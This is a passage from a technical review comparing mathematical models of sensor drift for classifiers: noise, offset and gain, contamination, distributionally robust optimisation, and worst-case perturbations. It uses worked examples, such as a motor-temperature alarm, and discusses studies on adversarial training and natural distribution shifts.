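Drift can change many features along only a few directions, because one physical cause affects them together. If contamination raised all of a sensor's resistances by 10%, seven of its eight features would change by 10%, and the eighth, the ratio of two resistances, would stay the same. The 16 sensors share a chamber, so the same contaminant could reach all of them and change 112 features.

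A singular vector may reflect more than one cause. The method makes the directions perpendicular, but the effects of contamination and a weakening heater might not be perpendicular to each other. If both occur, the first direction may be a blend of the two effects, and the second may describe the remaining movement.

A drift direction can also overlap with useful information. A loss of sensitivity changes the features much as a lower concentration does, so ignoring that direction could make it harder to estimate the concentration. For the Air Quality data, Landers removed the combination of sensor readings that best predicted carbon monoxide before looking for drift directions.

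The most important drift does not always occur where the readings vary most. In the *e-spacings* test, the strongest evidence of change came from the sixth and seventh principal components. An operator who plotted only the first two or three components could have missed the change.

### When later drift turns another way

Past directions are useful only if future drift follows them. To check this, an analyst can estimate the directions from early batches and calculate how much of a later movement d they capture:

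share captured = ‖Vᵀd‖² / ‖d‖²

With a single direction, the fraction of squared movement captured is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the old direction and the new movement. This fraction is 88% at 20°, 25% at 60° and zero at 90°.

When drift spans several directions, the largest angle between early and later estimates can understate how well the early directions predict later drift. Landers estimated two directions from the first 16 weeks of the Air Quality data and two more from the later period. The largest angle between the two pairs was 59.2°, not much smaller than the 65.9° for a random pair, yet the early directions captured 90.7% of the later squared movement. This can happen because the planes spanned by the two pairs can nearly share one direction while differing in the other, and most of the movement may follow the shared one. The movement probably also includes seasonal changes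 in weather and pollution, so the 90.7% does not show that sensor ageing was equally predictable.

A longer record does not guarantee a better forecast. The *AutoML* paper concludes that much of the gas sensors' drift is linear, because a classifier with straight boundaries was 97% accurate and one with curved boundaries was 98% accurate. But both were trained on data from all ten batches, so the result shows that straight boundaries can separate the gases when the training data cover every period. It is weak evidence that the drift continued in a straight line.

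A pattern found in earlier batches may not hold in a later one, as Seiter and colleagues found with batch 9. They selected 20 directions of variation common to batches 1–8, rather than directions in which the batch averages moved. In batch 9, a single direction accounted for 92% of the variation in the readings, but only 66% of that direction's squared length lay within the space spanned by the 20 shared directions. The shared directions explained 68% of the variation in batch 9, while 20 directions chosen from the pooled data, without regard to whether the batches agreed, explained 95%. In batch 10, the shared directions explained slightly more than the pooled ones, 96% compared with 93%. The gases and concentrations also differed between batches, so these figures do not show how much of the change came from the sensors.

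## Choosing a mathematical model of the drift

Measured offsets, fault rates and drift directions describe a sensor's past. To test a classifier against future drift, an engineer also needs a rule that generates or limits the changes. Research on robustness offers eight main kinds of rule. They range from rules that make changes at random to rules in which an imagined opponent who knows the classifier picks the most harmful change for each case separately.

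We can compare them using the motor alarm. Suppose the true temperatures again have an average of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 10 °C, and the alarm is perfect until something disturbs its thermometer by "3 °C". The alarm then gets from 1.4% to 18% of motors wrong, depending on what the 3 °C refers to.

### Random noise and simulated corruptions

Independent random noise adds a fresh random number to every reading:

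x′ = x + σe, with e drawn from a bell curve of standard deviation 1

With σ = 3 °C, the alarm is wrong for 1.4% of motors. Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, sets the amount of noise through the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_signal / P_noise)

Here P is the average power. At −2.5 decibels, the noise has 1.8 times the power of the signal.

Chance can also remove whole sensors. *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (2025) assumes that each type of sensor fails independently with probability p. If m is the number of sensor types and S is the set that has failed, then

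expected score = Σ_S p^|S| (1 − p)^(m − |S|) · score(S)

If four types each fail independently with probability p = 5%, two or more fail together only 1.4% of the time, so those combinations hardly affect the expected score. A shared battery or radio would make simultaneous failures far more common.

A detector can work well with missing sensors and still fail in noise. Kurosawa compared detectors of earthquakes and machine faults. Simple networks performed as well as a more elaborate one when sensors were missing, but in the noise test at −2.5 decibels, two of the simple networks had AUCs of 0.53 and 0.57, compared with 0.94 for the elaborate one.

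A corruption suite applies a list of such changes at several severities:

x′ = c_k(x, s), for corruption k at severity s

The tester usually reports the average score over all k and s, as in the common-corruption benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. This average gives corruptions that are rare in the field the same weight as common ones. To predict field performance, the tester would have to weight each score by how often that corruption occurs at that severity.

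### Offset and gain within measured ranges

A parametrised transformation changes every case by the same formula, with a few adjustable numbers. For a thermometer, the obvious choice is

x′ = b + g·x, with b and g inside measured ranges

An offset of 3 °C causes false alarms for 2.2% of motors and no missed alarms. The engineer can draw b and g at random to estimate the average loss of accuracy, or search their ranges for the worst pair. The worst pair depends on the classifier, but the search varies only b and g and considers only changes that the sensor could undergo.

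The same idea works for drift directions. If v₁ to v₄ are the four directions that Landers estimated from the gas sensors, then x′ = x + a₁v₁ + … + a₄v₄ describes drift in 128 features with four numbers, a₁ to a₄. This model cannot describe drift that later turns in a direction that is not a combination of these four, as the gas readings did in batch 9.

Some changes, such as the difference between two cameras, have no convenient formula. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trains a neural network to learn the transformation from images. Training requires examples of the change, so the network cannot model the effect of a camera that nobody has used yet.

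### A distribution that moves a little at a time

The next model gives no formula for the change and limits only its speed. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)|

As Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, define it, learning under drift requires

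TV(D_t, D_{t+1}) ≤ Δ at every step t

where D_t is the joint distribution of features and label. A frozen classifier's error can then rise by at most nΔ over n steps. This guarantee can be very loose. A 3 °C offset in the thermometer moves the joint distribution by 0.13, so the guarantee allows 13 percentage points of extra error when the actual figure is 2.2.

The model is more useful for a classifier that keeps learning from new labelled examples. Training on the last n examples causes two kinds of error. Ignoring constant factors, they are

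√(d/n) + nΔ

where d measures the complexity of the set of classifiers under consideration. The first term is the error from having few examples, and the second comes from using old ones. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.000001, the best n is about 13,600 and the sum is 0.04. If the drift is 1,000 times faster, the best n falls to about 136 and the sum rises to 0.4. In general, the error grows as (dΔ)^(1/3). Ma and colleagues note that it improves to (dΔ)^(1/2) if some classifier in the set is perfect at every step.

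An engineer rarely knows Δ. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives a method that does almost as well without knowing it. The method assumes that observations are independent, which successive sensor readings usually are not.

A looser version limits the total movement over T steps instead of the speed. *Retrieval-Augmented Memory for Online Learning* (2025) writes the total as

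V_T = Σ_t dist(D_t, D_{t−1})

A budget for total drift leaves out how the drift is spread over time, as *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) points out, so one sensor replacement can produce the same total as years of slow wear. It also penalises recurring change. If every motor warms by 5 °C and cools again over the seasons, this adds 10 °C of movement each year, although the distribution ends where it began. For replacements and software updates, it is more natural to assume that the distribution stays constant between jumps.

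The distances between successive batches of readings give an estimate of the drift. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that readings must move to turn one distribution into the other. It suits this purpose better than total variation, which ignores how far the readings move. If a noiseless thermometer's reading of a reference sample changes from 60 to 60.1 °C, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 °C, but the total variation distance is already 1, its maximum. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses a bound on the final error to show that step-by-step adaptation works when the sum of the Wasserstein distances between successive batches is small.

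*Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) suggests using samples and a fast approximation to estimate the distances. It also estimates how much P(Y|X) has changed by comparing the predictions of models from two successive steps. This second estimate is unreliable for an ageing sensor because, without new labels, both models can keep making the same mistakes while the true P(Y|X) changes.

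### Contamination of a fraction of cases

Huber's contamination model leaves most cases alone and puts no limit on what happens to the rest:

P′ = (1 − ε)P + εH

A randomly chosen fraction ε of the cases comes from an arbitrary distribution H, which may be the worst one for the classifier. If the original error is R, the new error is at most (1 − ε)R + ε.

The fraction ε refers to cases, and a case can contain several readings. Suppose that interference corrupts 5% of readings and that the classifier takes nine successive readings as one case. If the errors are independent, 37% of cases contain at least one bad reading. If the errors come in bursts that last 20 readings on average, only 7% do. Setting ε to 5% would underestimate the fraction of corrupted cases in both situations.

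Huber also found the best way to decide between two known distributions, p and q, from many readings, some of which are contaminated. The usual method multiplies the likelihood ratios p(x)/q(x) of all the readings. Huber's method first clips each ratio to a fixed range. In the earlier example, healthy and worn motors in winter average 60 °C and 75 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C. On a logarithmic scale, a typical healthy reading contributes 4.5 units of evidence that the motor is healthy. A spike that reads 120 °C contributes 31.5 units of evidence that it is worn, which cancels seven healthy readings without clipping but only one if the evidence from each reading is clipped at 4.5 units.

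The right amount of clipping depends on ε. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) constructs pairs of distributions for which slightly underestimating ε makes the test no better than guessing, however many readings it uses. Slightly overestimating ε can greatly increase the number of readings needed. These are extreme examples in which each reading can take only three values, so they prove that small errors in ε can be this harmful, but don't show how often they are.

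Vallinayagam and colleagues also found that letting an opponent see all the data before choosing the contamination has at most the effect of slightly increasing ε. For this kind of test, the size of the contaminated fraction therefore matters much more than whether the contamination depends on the data.

They also study subtractive contamination, which removes readings selectively:

P′(x) ≤ (1 + ε) P(x) for every x

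This fits the loose connector that loses 40% of readings from overheated motors but only 4% from the others. Losing 4% from every motor would not change the distribution of the remaining readings, so ε includes only the additional losses from overheated motors and is about 0.9%. Even so, overheated motors' share of the readings falls from 2.3% to 1.4%.

### The worst distribution within a distance

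Distributionally robust optimisation considers every distribution Q within a set distance ρ of the training distribution P and looks for the one that gives the classifier the largest average loss:

worst-case risk = max E_Q[loss], over all Q with distance(Q, P) ≤ ρ

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that the radius ρ is adjustable and that setting it to zero leaves only P. The choice of distance determines which kinds of drift the model can represent.

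An f-divergence (many papers write φ-divergence) compares probabilities:

D(Q, P) = Σ_i P_i φ(Q_i / P_i), with φ convex and φ(1) = 0

When P consists of recorded cases, as in *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), this means reweighting them. The model can make rare cases common but cannot create a reading missing from the records. It therefore suits a change in the mix of people or classes, but not an offset that produces new values.

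With φ(t) = (t − 1)² and a radius of θ, the worst error has a simple formula:

R′ = R + √(θR(1 − R))

For R = 5% and θ = 0.1, the worst-case error is 12%. Raising the share of worn motors from 10% to 19.5% also gives a divergence of 0.1, so an engineer who expects the class proportions to shift that much could use this radius.

The Wasserstein distance allows the readings themselves to move. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, use a version based on squared distances:

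W(Q, P) = min √(E‖x′ − x‖²), over all ways of pairing readings from Q with readings from P

A limit on the Wasserstein distance W restricts only the average change in the readings, so the opponent can leave most readings alone and make large changes to a few. With a radius of 3 °C, the opponent does the most harm by moving readings within about 10.9 °C of the alarm's threshold just across it and leaving all others unchanged. The alarm is then wrong for 18% of motors. Shifting every reading by 3 °C gives the same Wasserstein distance but causes about an eighth as many errors.

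Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replace the fixed radius with a penalty λ, which turns the search over distributions into a separate search for each recorded case z:

E[max over z′ of (loss(z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖²)]

A large λ makes the search problem easy but keeps z′ so close to z that the opponent has little power. For a neural network, a λ small enough to be useful usually makes the problem too hard to solve exactly.

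If drift is modeled as a ball of distributions, the ball's radius should come from measured drift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) finds that this model has an advantage when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, because the radius can be set to that size. When past records reveal the direction, the ball mostly protects against shifts in directions in which the sensor does not drift.

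The cost of movement can also differ between features. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) sets it from past data or an expert's judgement. If feature j stays within u_j of its original value with probability ρ_j, its cost per unit is

γ_j = −ln(1 − ρ_j) / u_j

The penalty is 1.0 per degree for a temperature that stays within 3 °C with 95% probability, and 0.3 per percentage point for a humidity that stays within 10 points. The opponent therefore incurs a smaller penalty for moving a feature that has often moved before.

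### Worst-case removal of features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, had failing sensors and dead camera pixels in mind. Their opponent sets up to K features to zero. For a classifier that uses the sign of w·x, with labels y of +1 or −1, feature j contributes y·w_j·x_j towards the correct answer. The most harmful removal takes away the K largest contributions:

remaining margin = y·w·x − (sum of the K largest y·w_j·x_j)

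If four features contribute 3, 1, 1 and −0.5, the margin is 4.5. Removing one feature at random leaves a margin of 3.4 on average, but removing the largest contributor leaves 1.5. Removing all three positive contributors leaves −0.5, and the classifier misclassifies the example.

In the main version of the model, the opponent can remove different features from each case. In a second version, the same features disappear from every case, which is closer to a sensor failing permanently. Globerson and Roweis call the second version less pessimistic but harder to compute, because the program may have to try every combination. There are about 230 trillion ways to remove 10 of the gas dataset's 128 features. But the eight features from one sensor tend to fail together, and there are only 120 ways to lose two of the 16 sensors.

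Researchers disagree about whether to plan for the worst-case removal of features or the average one. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) objects that worst-case methods guard against a very unlikely scenario, and minimises the average loss over random corruption instead. Globerson and Roweis argue that random deletion may not match how features really disappear, and that planning for the worst avoids having to know how they do. The choice depends on what the engineer can measure. A long record of which sensors failed, and when, makes it possible to estimate an average, but a new device has no such record.

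### The worst change to each input

In the most studied model of worst-case corruption, the opponent may change every input separately, up to a limit r:

worst-case loss = E[max loss(y, f(x + u)), over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ r]

The norm ‖u‖ can be the ordinary length of u or its largest entry in absolute value. Robey uses the largest entry, with limits of 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for small colour photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the second limit means every pixel can change by up to about 3% of the full range.

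For a classifier based on w·x, *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) notes that the worst displacement is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. A displacement of length r in that direction changes the score by r‖w‖. A random displacement of the same length in d dimensions changes it by only about r‖w‖/√d. With 128 features, the worst displacement therefore changes the score about 11 times as much as a typical random one.

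With one feature and r = 3 °C, the alarm is wrong for 3.4% of motors, because the opponent can raise the readings of motors just below 80 °C and lower those of motors just above it. An ageing thermometer cannot do both. The error rate is still far below the 18% for a Wasserstein radius of 3 °C, because that model allows all the same changes and more. How models rank by hostility therefore depends on the limits they place on changes as well as on what the opponent knows.

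Protecting each input separately can also protect against a small offset, so Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues go too far when they write that it does not protect against global shifts. An offset of 3 °C moves each reading by exactly 3 °C, so a limit of r = 3 covers it. The same limit does not cover an offset of 4 °C or a change in how common each class is.

### How the models' assumptions differ

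| Model | Who or what chooses the change | Can it depend on the classifier? | Per case or whole stream | Memory in time | How to estimate the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Chance | No | Each reading | None | Spread of repeated readings of one sample |
| Corruption suite | The tester | No | One type and severity per test | Usually none | Compare severities with faults in the field |
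| Offset and gain in measured ranges | Chance or the tester | Only if the tester searches for the worst values | Whole stream, or each device | Constant, or a ramp | Reference measurements at two or more values, repeated over time |
| Limited movement per step | Anything within the limit | Yes, as the bounds cover every sequence | Whole stream | Yes, each distribution stays near the last | Distances between successive batches |
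| Huber contamination | Chance picks the cases, an opponent their new values | Yes | A random fraction of cases | None | Share of corrupted cases in checked records |
| Worst distribution within a distance | An opponent | Yes | Whole distribution | None | Distances between early and late batches |
| Worst-case feature removal | An opponent | Yes | Each case, or the same features throughout | None, or permanent | Largest number of sensors lost at once |
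| Worst change to each input | An opponent | Yes | Each case | None | Largest movement of a reference sample's readings |

Estimates in the last column need a correction for ordinary noise. Two batches from an unchanged sensor will differ slightly, and with few readings this difference can look like drift. The distance between two random halves of the same batch shows how large this difference is.

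### Matching a model to real drift

| Real change | Closest model | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of precision | Independent noise | Large errors, and errors that persist between readings |
| Offset, gain error, slow ramp or replaced device | Offset and gain in measured ranges | Curved responses and crosstalk |
| Clipping | A transformation that cuts readings off at a limit | Changes in the limit itself |
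| Dead or stuck sensor | Removal of the same sensor from every case | A stuck value can look like a real reading |
| Occasional spikes | Huber contamination | Timing |
| Bursts of interference or lost data | Gilbert–Elliott model | Very long bursts, and losses that depend on the label |
| Readings lost more often in one class | Subtractive contamination | Timing |
| Different mix of people or classes | Worst distribution within an f-divergence | Readings unlike any in the records |
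| Seasons | Limited movement per step | The return to earlier conditions |
| Software update or new upstream model | Constant distributions with a jump, plus a transformation fitted to paired data | Information that the update destroys |
| New definition of a class | A change in the label's causal mechanism | Causes that nobody recorded |

The worst change to each input describes a deliberate attack, and other models fit each of these kinds of drift more closely. No ageing process shifts each input in a different direction according to the classifier's weights. The worst-case model's value for sensor drift depends on whether its limit happens to cover the real changes, and on the drawbacks of guarding against it.

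Several changes usually happen together, and an engineer can combine their models. For one sensor,

x_t = b_t + g_t·z_t + σe_t when the link is good, and x_t is missing when it is bad

Here b_t and g_t change slowly, e_t changes with every reading, and the Gilbert–Elliott model switches the link between good and bad states. Each part has its own time scale, which a single radius cannot represent.

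### Weakening one causal link in a simulation

The models described so far mainly change the inputs. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) simulates concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise.

The data come from a survey of mental health among technology workers. The label is whether a person has sought treatment, and the features are 22 other answers. An algorithm inferred which variables affect which, within constraints the researchers set, and regressions provided the coefficients. Two classifiers trained on the real data performed about equally well on real and simulated respondents.

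The researchers then imagined that people whose mental health interferes with their work become less likely to seek treatment. In the equation for treatment, they weakened the coefficient β of work interference in 20 equal steps:

β′ = (1 + δ)β, with δ going from 0 to −0.5

All the other equations stayed the same. At each step, they generated new respondents and tested the frozen classifier, a set of decision trees. Their main measure was precision, the share of people classified as having sought treatment who really had. They set 0.7 as the lowest acceptable value.

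Precision fell from 0.783 to 0.688, and the researchers estimated the breaking point at a weakening of about 35%. Over 50 repetitions, the breaking point averaged 33%, with a 95% interval of 21–44%, so the estimate is rough. Three alternative causal graphs gave breaking points of 30–40%. The researchers report that recall, the share of treated people the classifier finds, remained stable, but their detailed results show a fall from 0.833 to 0.733.

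Lafrance and colleagues repeated the test on the five features that most influenced the classifier's predictions. Precision fell persistently below 0.7 only when work interference weakened, and the other features mattered much less.

For comparison, they shuffled the work-interference answers among a growing share of respondents. This keeps the overall distribution but breaks the answers' links with treatment and the other features.

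| Step | Coefficient weakened by | Precision | Answers shuffled | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.783 | 0% | 0.783 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 0.734 | 25% | 0.723 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.707 | 50% | 0.701 |
| 15 | 37.5% | 0.656 | 75% | 0.617 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.688 | 100% | 0.545 |

Lafrance and colleagues conclude that shuffling does more damage at high levels because it destroys relationships indiscriminately. However, at each step they shuffle twice the percentage by which they weaken the coefficient. When both percentages are 50%, precision is 0.688 with the weakened coefficient and 0.701 with shuffling, and the F1 scores are 0.710 and 0.707, respectively. This comparison is also inexact because the two percentages measure different things, but it removes most of the apparent difference. The experiment does not establish that one kind of drift is more harmful than the other at equal strength.

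They also ran three standard monitors on the inputs. The first measured how far each feature's distribution had moved and raised an alert if any shift exceeded a threshold. It raised alerts at 14 of the 21 steps, starting at a weakening of only 5%, and these were unrelated to the size of the drift. With 22 features and 500 respondents per step, random variation was enough to trigger them. The second monitor, a statistical test for changes in single features, never found a significant change in work interference. The third looked for unusual combinations of features and never raised an alert. The paper sometimes describes these results as no alarm at all, but the first monitor did raise an alert at the estimated breaking point, although nobody could have distinguished it from the false ones.

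No improvement to these monitors would have helped, because the distribution of the inputs did not change. Treatment affects no other variable in the model, so weakening its equation changes the joint distribution from P(X)P(Y|X) to P(X)P′(Y|X). P(X) stays exactly the same, so even unlimited input data would not reveal the change. Barboza and colleagues prove more generally that if a label does not affect any of the features, a change in its mechanism alters P(Y|X) but not P(X).

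Detecting such a change requires labels. With immediate labels, a monitor set to raise an alarm when precision fell by more than 5 percentage points first did so when the weakening reached 15%. When labels arrived a month late, the monitor raised no alarm during the simulation, which covered about 35 simulated days.

An ageing sensor is usually easier to notice because its readings normally shift too. The survey simulation more closely matches the factory that tightens its standard.

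## Deciding whether worst-case protection fits the drift

Protection against worst-case corruption covers an ageing sensor only if the perturbation budget is large enough, and a larger budget can reduce accuracy. Both effects can be calculated exactly in a simple case with one feature and two classes.

### Two classes and one threshold

Suppose two classes are equally common. Readings average −1 in the lower class and +1 in the upper class, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A threshold at 0 misclassifies 15.9% of cases, and no other threshold does better.

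The table gives the error of this frozen classifier after several changes to the readings. The last column gives the lowest error an engineer who knew the change could reach by moving the threshold.

| Change | Error, lower class | Error, upper class | Average error | After the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Offset of 0.5 on every reading | 30.9% | 6.7% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
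| Opponent moves each reading by up to 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Offset of 2 on every reading | 84.1% | 0.1% | 42.1% | 15.9% |
| Added noise with a variance of 1 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |

An offset of 0.5 adds 2.9 percentage points to the error, while an opponent with the same budget adds 15. The opponent pushes readings from the lower class up and readings from the upper class down, so errors increase in both classes. The offset pushes all readings up, which increases errors in the lower class but reduces them in the upper one.

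The gap is even wider for small changes:

extra error from a shared offset b ≈ 0.12b²

extra error from an opponent with budget b ≈ 0.24b

At b = 0.1, the offset adds 0.12 percentage points and the opponent adds 2.5. A shared offset has the same effect as moving the threshold in the opposite direction, and near the best threshold a small move makes almost no difference.

The lower class has an error of 30.9% in both cases, which the average does not show. If mistakes on that class matter most, the worst-case figure is not too high.

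Worst-case planning can also underestimate the error. An engineer who had planned for changes of up to 0.5 would expect an error of at most 30.9%, but an offset of 2 raises it to 42.1%. Any shared offset above about 1.3 pushes the error above that limit. A sensor that drifts by 0.1 a month exceeds the budget of 0.5 after five months, and after 13 it causes more error than the worst-case opponent could within that budget. A larger budget only postpones this, and with a budget of 1 the opponent can make the two classes' readings indistinguishable, so no classifier could do better than guessing.

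In this example, the best threshold against the opponent is still 0 for any budget below 1. Training against the opponent therefore produces the same classifier as training without one, and drift harms it just as much.

When one class is rarer, the protection changes the threshold and lowers accuracy. If only 10% of cases belong to the upper class, the best ordinary threshold is 1.10 and the error is 7.0%. The best threshold against an opponent with a budget of 0.5 is 2.20. If no opponent appears, that threshold gives an error of 8.9%, and the classifier misses 88% of the upper class instead of 54%. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) proves that under certain conditions this loss of accuracy is locally smallest when the classes are balanced.

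### Changes that a correction can undo

Subtracting the offset brings the error back to 15.9%, whether the offset was 0.5 or 2. A rough estimate of the offset is enough, since an estimate that is wrong by 0.1 raises the error only to 16.0%.

Moving the threshold does not help with noise, which raises the variance of each class from 1 to 2 but leaves the best threshold at 0. No calculation on a single reading can achieve an error below 24.0%, because the noise has destroyed information. A large but measurable offset may therefore matter less than a moderate loss of precision.

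The average of about 200 unlabelled readings would estimate the offset with a standard error of 0.1, provided the mix of classes stays the same. If the upper class grows to 75% of cases, the average rises by 0.5 even though the sensor has not drifted. Subtracting 0.5 would then raise the error from 15.9% to 24.8%. Measuring a reference sample avoids this mistake.

Subtracting an offset does not work against the opponent, who moves the two classes in opposite directions and so leaves the overall average at 0.

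### From one feature to many

With many features, the direction of a change matters as well as its size. For example, a classifier might use 128 features with independent noise of standard deviation 1, with the difference between the classes spread evenly over them so that the two class averages are still 2 apart. The best linear score w·x then behaves exactly like the single reading, so the error is again 15.9%.

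A change u moves this score by

‖w‖ ‖u‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and the weights. The opponent chooses θ so that the whole length counts, and a length of 0.5 raises the error to 30.9%. In a random direction, the typical effect is smaller by the usual factor of √d, or about 11 for 128 features, because the average of cos²θ is 1/d. A random change of length 0.5 moves the score by about 0.04 and leaves the error at 15.9%.

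This factor applies only to changes of equal length. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature has a length of about 11.3 and raises the error to 24.0%, the same as with one feature.

Shared drift usually lies between the random change and the worst one. Suppose a common cause, such as an ageing power supply, adds 0.044 to every feature, which makes a change of length 0.5. If the classifier's weights are all equal and positive, as they would be if every feature were higher in the upper class, the score moves by the full 0.5. If half of the weights are negative, the contributions cancel and the score does not change. Even when the score moves by the full 0.5, the error rises only to 18.8%, because every case moves in the same direction.

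Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend the comparison to nonlinear classifiers. They measure the shortest change that alters the label of a given input. They then restrict the change to a random subspace, meaning all combinations of m randomly chosen directions, and search for the shortest one there:

shortest change in the subspace ≈ √(d/m) × shortest change in any direction

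Setting m = 1 gives a random direction, and m = d gives the worst case. For 128 features and four directions, the number Landers estimated from the gas sensors, the factor is about 5.7. The exact bounds are loose when m is small. For a two-class linear classifier and four directions, they place the factor between about 2.7 and 20 with a probability of at least 70%.

Similar bounds hold for a nonlinear classifier if the boundary between classes is nearly flat. The measure of flatness is the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. This radius must be large compared with the input's distance from the boundary, and larger still when m is a small fraction of d.

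Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four combinations of neural network and image dataset, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces with as few as a hundredth of the dimensions. On average, the measured lengths were within 10% of the prediction. When they restricted the changes to combinations of three printed words in various positions and sizes, a network still labelled an image that looked unaltered as "pineapple". These directions were far from random, so the rule may hold roughly for some structured changes too. But the rule can fail badly when drift resembles a real difference between classes. For example, a loss of sensitivity that looks like a lower concentration can move the score almost as far as the worst change of the same length.

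How much an engineer can infer from image research depends heavily on the number of features. In the largest images tested, √d is nearly 400, so a random change has to be very large to matter. But √d is only 2 for a classifier with four sensor readings, so almost any drift has a fair chance of pointing in a harmful direction.

### Image classifiers in 2020

The usual way to build worst-case protection into a neural network is adversarial training, which searches for a harmful change to each training example and trains the network on the result. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this and other methods helped with changes that nobody had designed. The study ran 204 models in 213 test conditions, all based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its percentages describe the models of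 that time, but its method of measuring robustness is still useful.

A model can score well under a shift simply because it is more accurate everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore used 78 ordinary models to fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on standard ones. They defined two measures:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(standard accuracy)

relative robustness = accuracy under shift − the unprotected model's accuracy under shift

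The first is positive if a model loses less accuracy under the shift than its standard accuracy would predict. The second is positive if the protection makes the model more accurate under the shift. A useful method needs both to be positive.

Two of the tests used video. For each labelled frame, Taori and colleagues scored a model on its worst prediction among the neighbouring frames, up to ten on either side. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. For the adversarially trained versions of ResNet50, the averages were 4.3 and 3.9 points. But on the worst frames, those versions were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on average than the plain ResNet50, because their lower starting accuracy outweighed their smaller drop when the frames changed.

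This test should suit adversarial training because it selects the most harmful of several nearly identical images. On new photographs collected to reproduce the ImageNet test set, robustness to attacks was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness (−0.05). On three other datasets, correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.36.

There were exceptions in both directions. One adversarially trained model was 5.7 points more accurate than its unprotected counterpart on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. But adversarially trained models became less robust to changes in contrast, which resemble a gain error. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and its gains were small and inconsistent.

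Taori and colleagues warn against using their results as a reason to stop studying attacks, which they call "a genuine security problem".

### How the protection changes the weights

The results are mixed partly because adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on its less dependable features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) analyse this for linear models in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. If a model uses only its best feature, an opponent can concentrate the whole budget on that feature. Giving some weight to other, less predictive features forces the opponent to spread the budget.

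For example, two sensors both average −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with independent errors. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the precise sensor and 1 for the noisy one. The best ordinary classifier weights the precise sensor over the noisy one by 4 to 1. Against an opponent who can make a change of total length 0.5, the best ratio is 2.6 to 1.

| Change | Error, ordinary weights | Error, worst-case weights |
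|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Opponent with a total length of 0.5 | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Offset of 1 in the precise sensor | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| Offset of 2 in the noisy sensor | 4.5% | 8.2% |

Each offset is two standard deviations for the sensor that drifts. The worst-case weights reduce the error if the precise sensor drifts, but nearly double it if the noisy one does. Cheap sensors are often both noisier and quicker to drift, in which case the protection would increase the error.

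The result depends on whether the sensors share one budget. If each sensor has its own limit of 0.5, the opponent can alter both fully, so the best weights remain 4 to 1. Moayeri and colleagues find that with separate limits, harmful reliance on the less dependable feature appears only when that feature has a larger scale than the other.

They then compared 20 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. In photographs, the background often predicts the object without determining it, so it serves as the less dependable feature. The adversarially trained models did as well as their ordinary accuracy would suggest on simulated noise and blur, which affect object and background alike, but worse than that on photographs of household objects in unusual settings and positions. In another test, replacing the background with one from a random class caused a relative drop in accuracy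 of 18.9% for one adversarially trained ResNet50 and 9.7% for the ordinary version. Testing only on simulated corruption would not have revealed this weakness.

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026), Wang, Pan and Wang present a theory of when the effect reverses. They consider a core feature that always agrees with the label and a second feature that agrees with it in most of the training data but only half of the test data. They train one classifier, use it to generate harmful changes to the training data, and train a second classifier on the changed data.

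When the change to each feature is limited separately, the second classifier does better on the test data if the misleading feature agrees with the label only moderately often, or if it agrees very often but the core feature separates the classes more clearly. If the misleading feature agrees very often and also separates the classes more clearly than the core feature, the changes make the classifier worse. When the limit was on the total length of the change, Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain.

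The calculations use a budget of only 0.01, and the experiments use artificial data with two features. Full adversarial training gave the same pattern as the simplified procedure. The theory is difficult to apply to real sensors because it requires knowing which feature is misleading and how well each feature separates the classes. It also describes a change in how a feature relates to the label, so it does not cover a simple offset in a sensor's readings.

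### Later tests on recordings, weather and sensor faults

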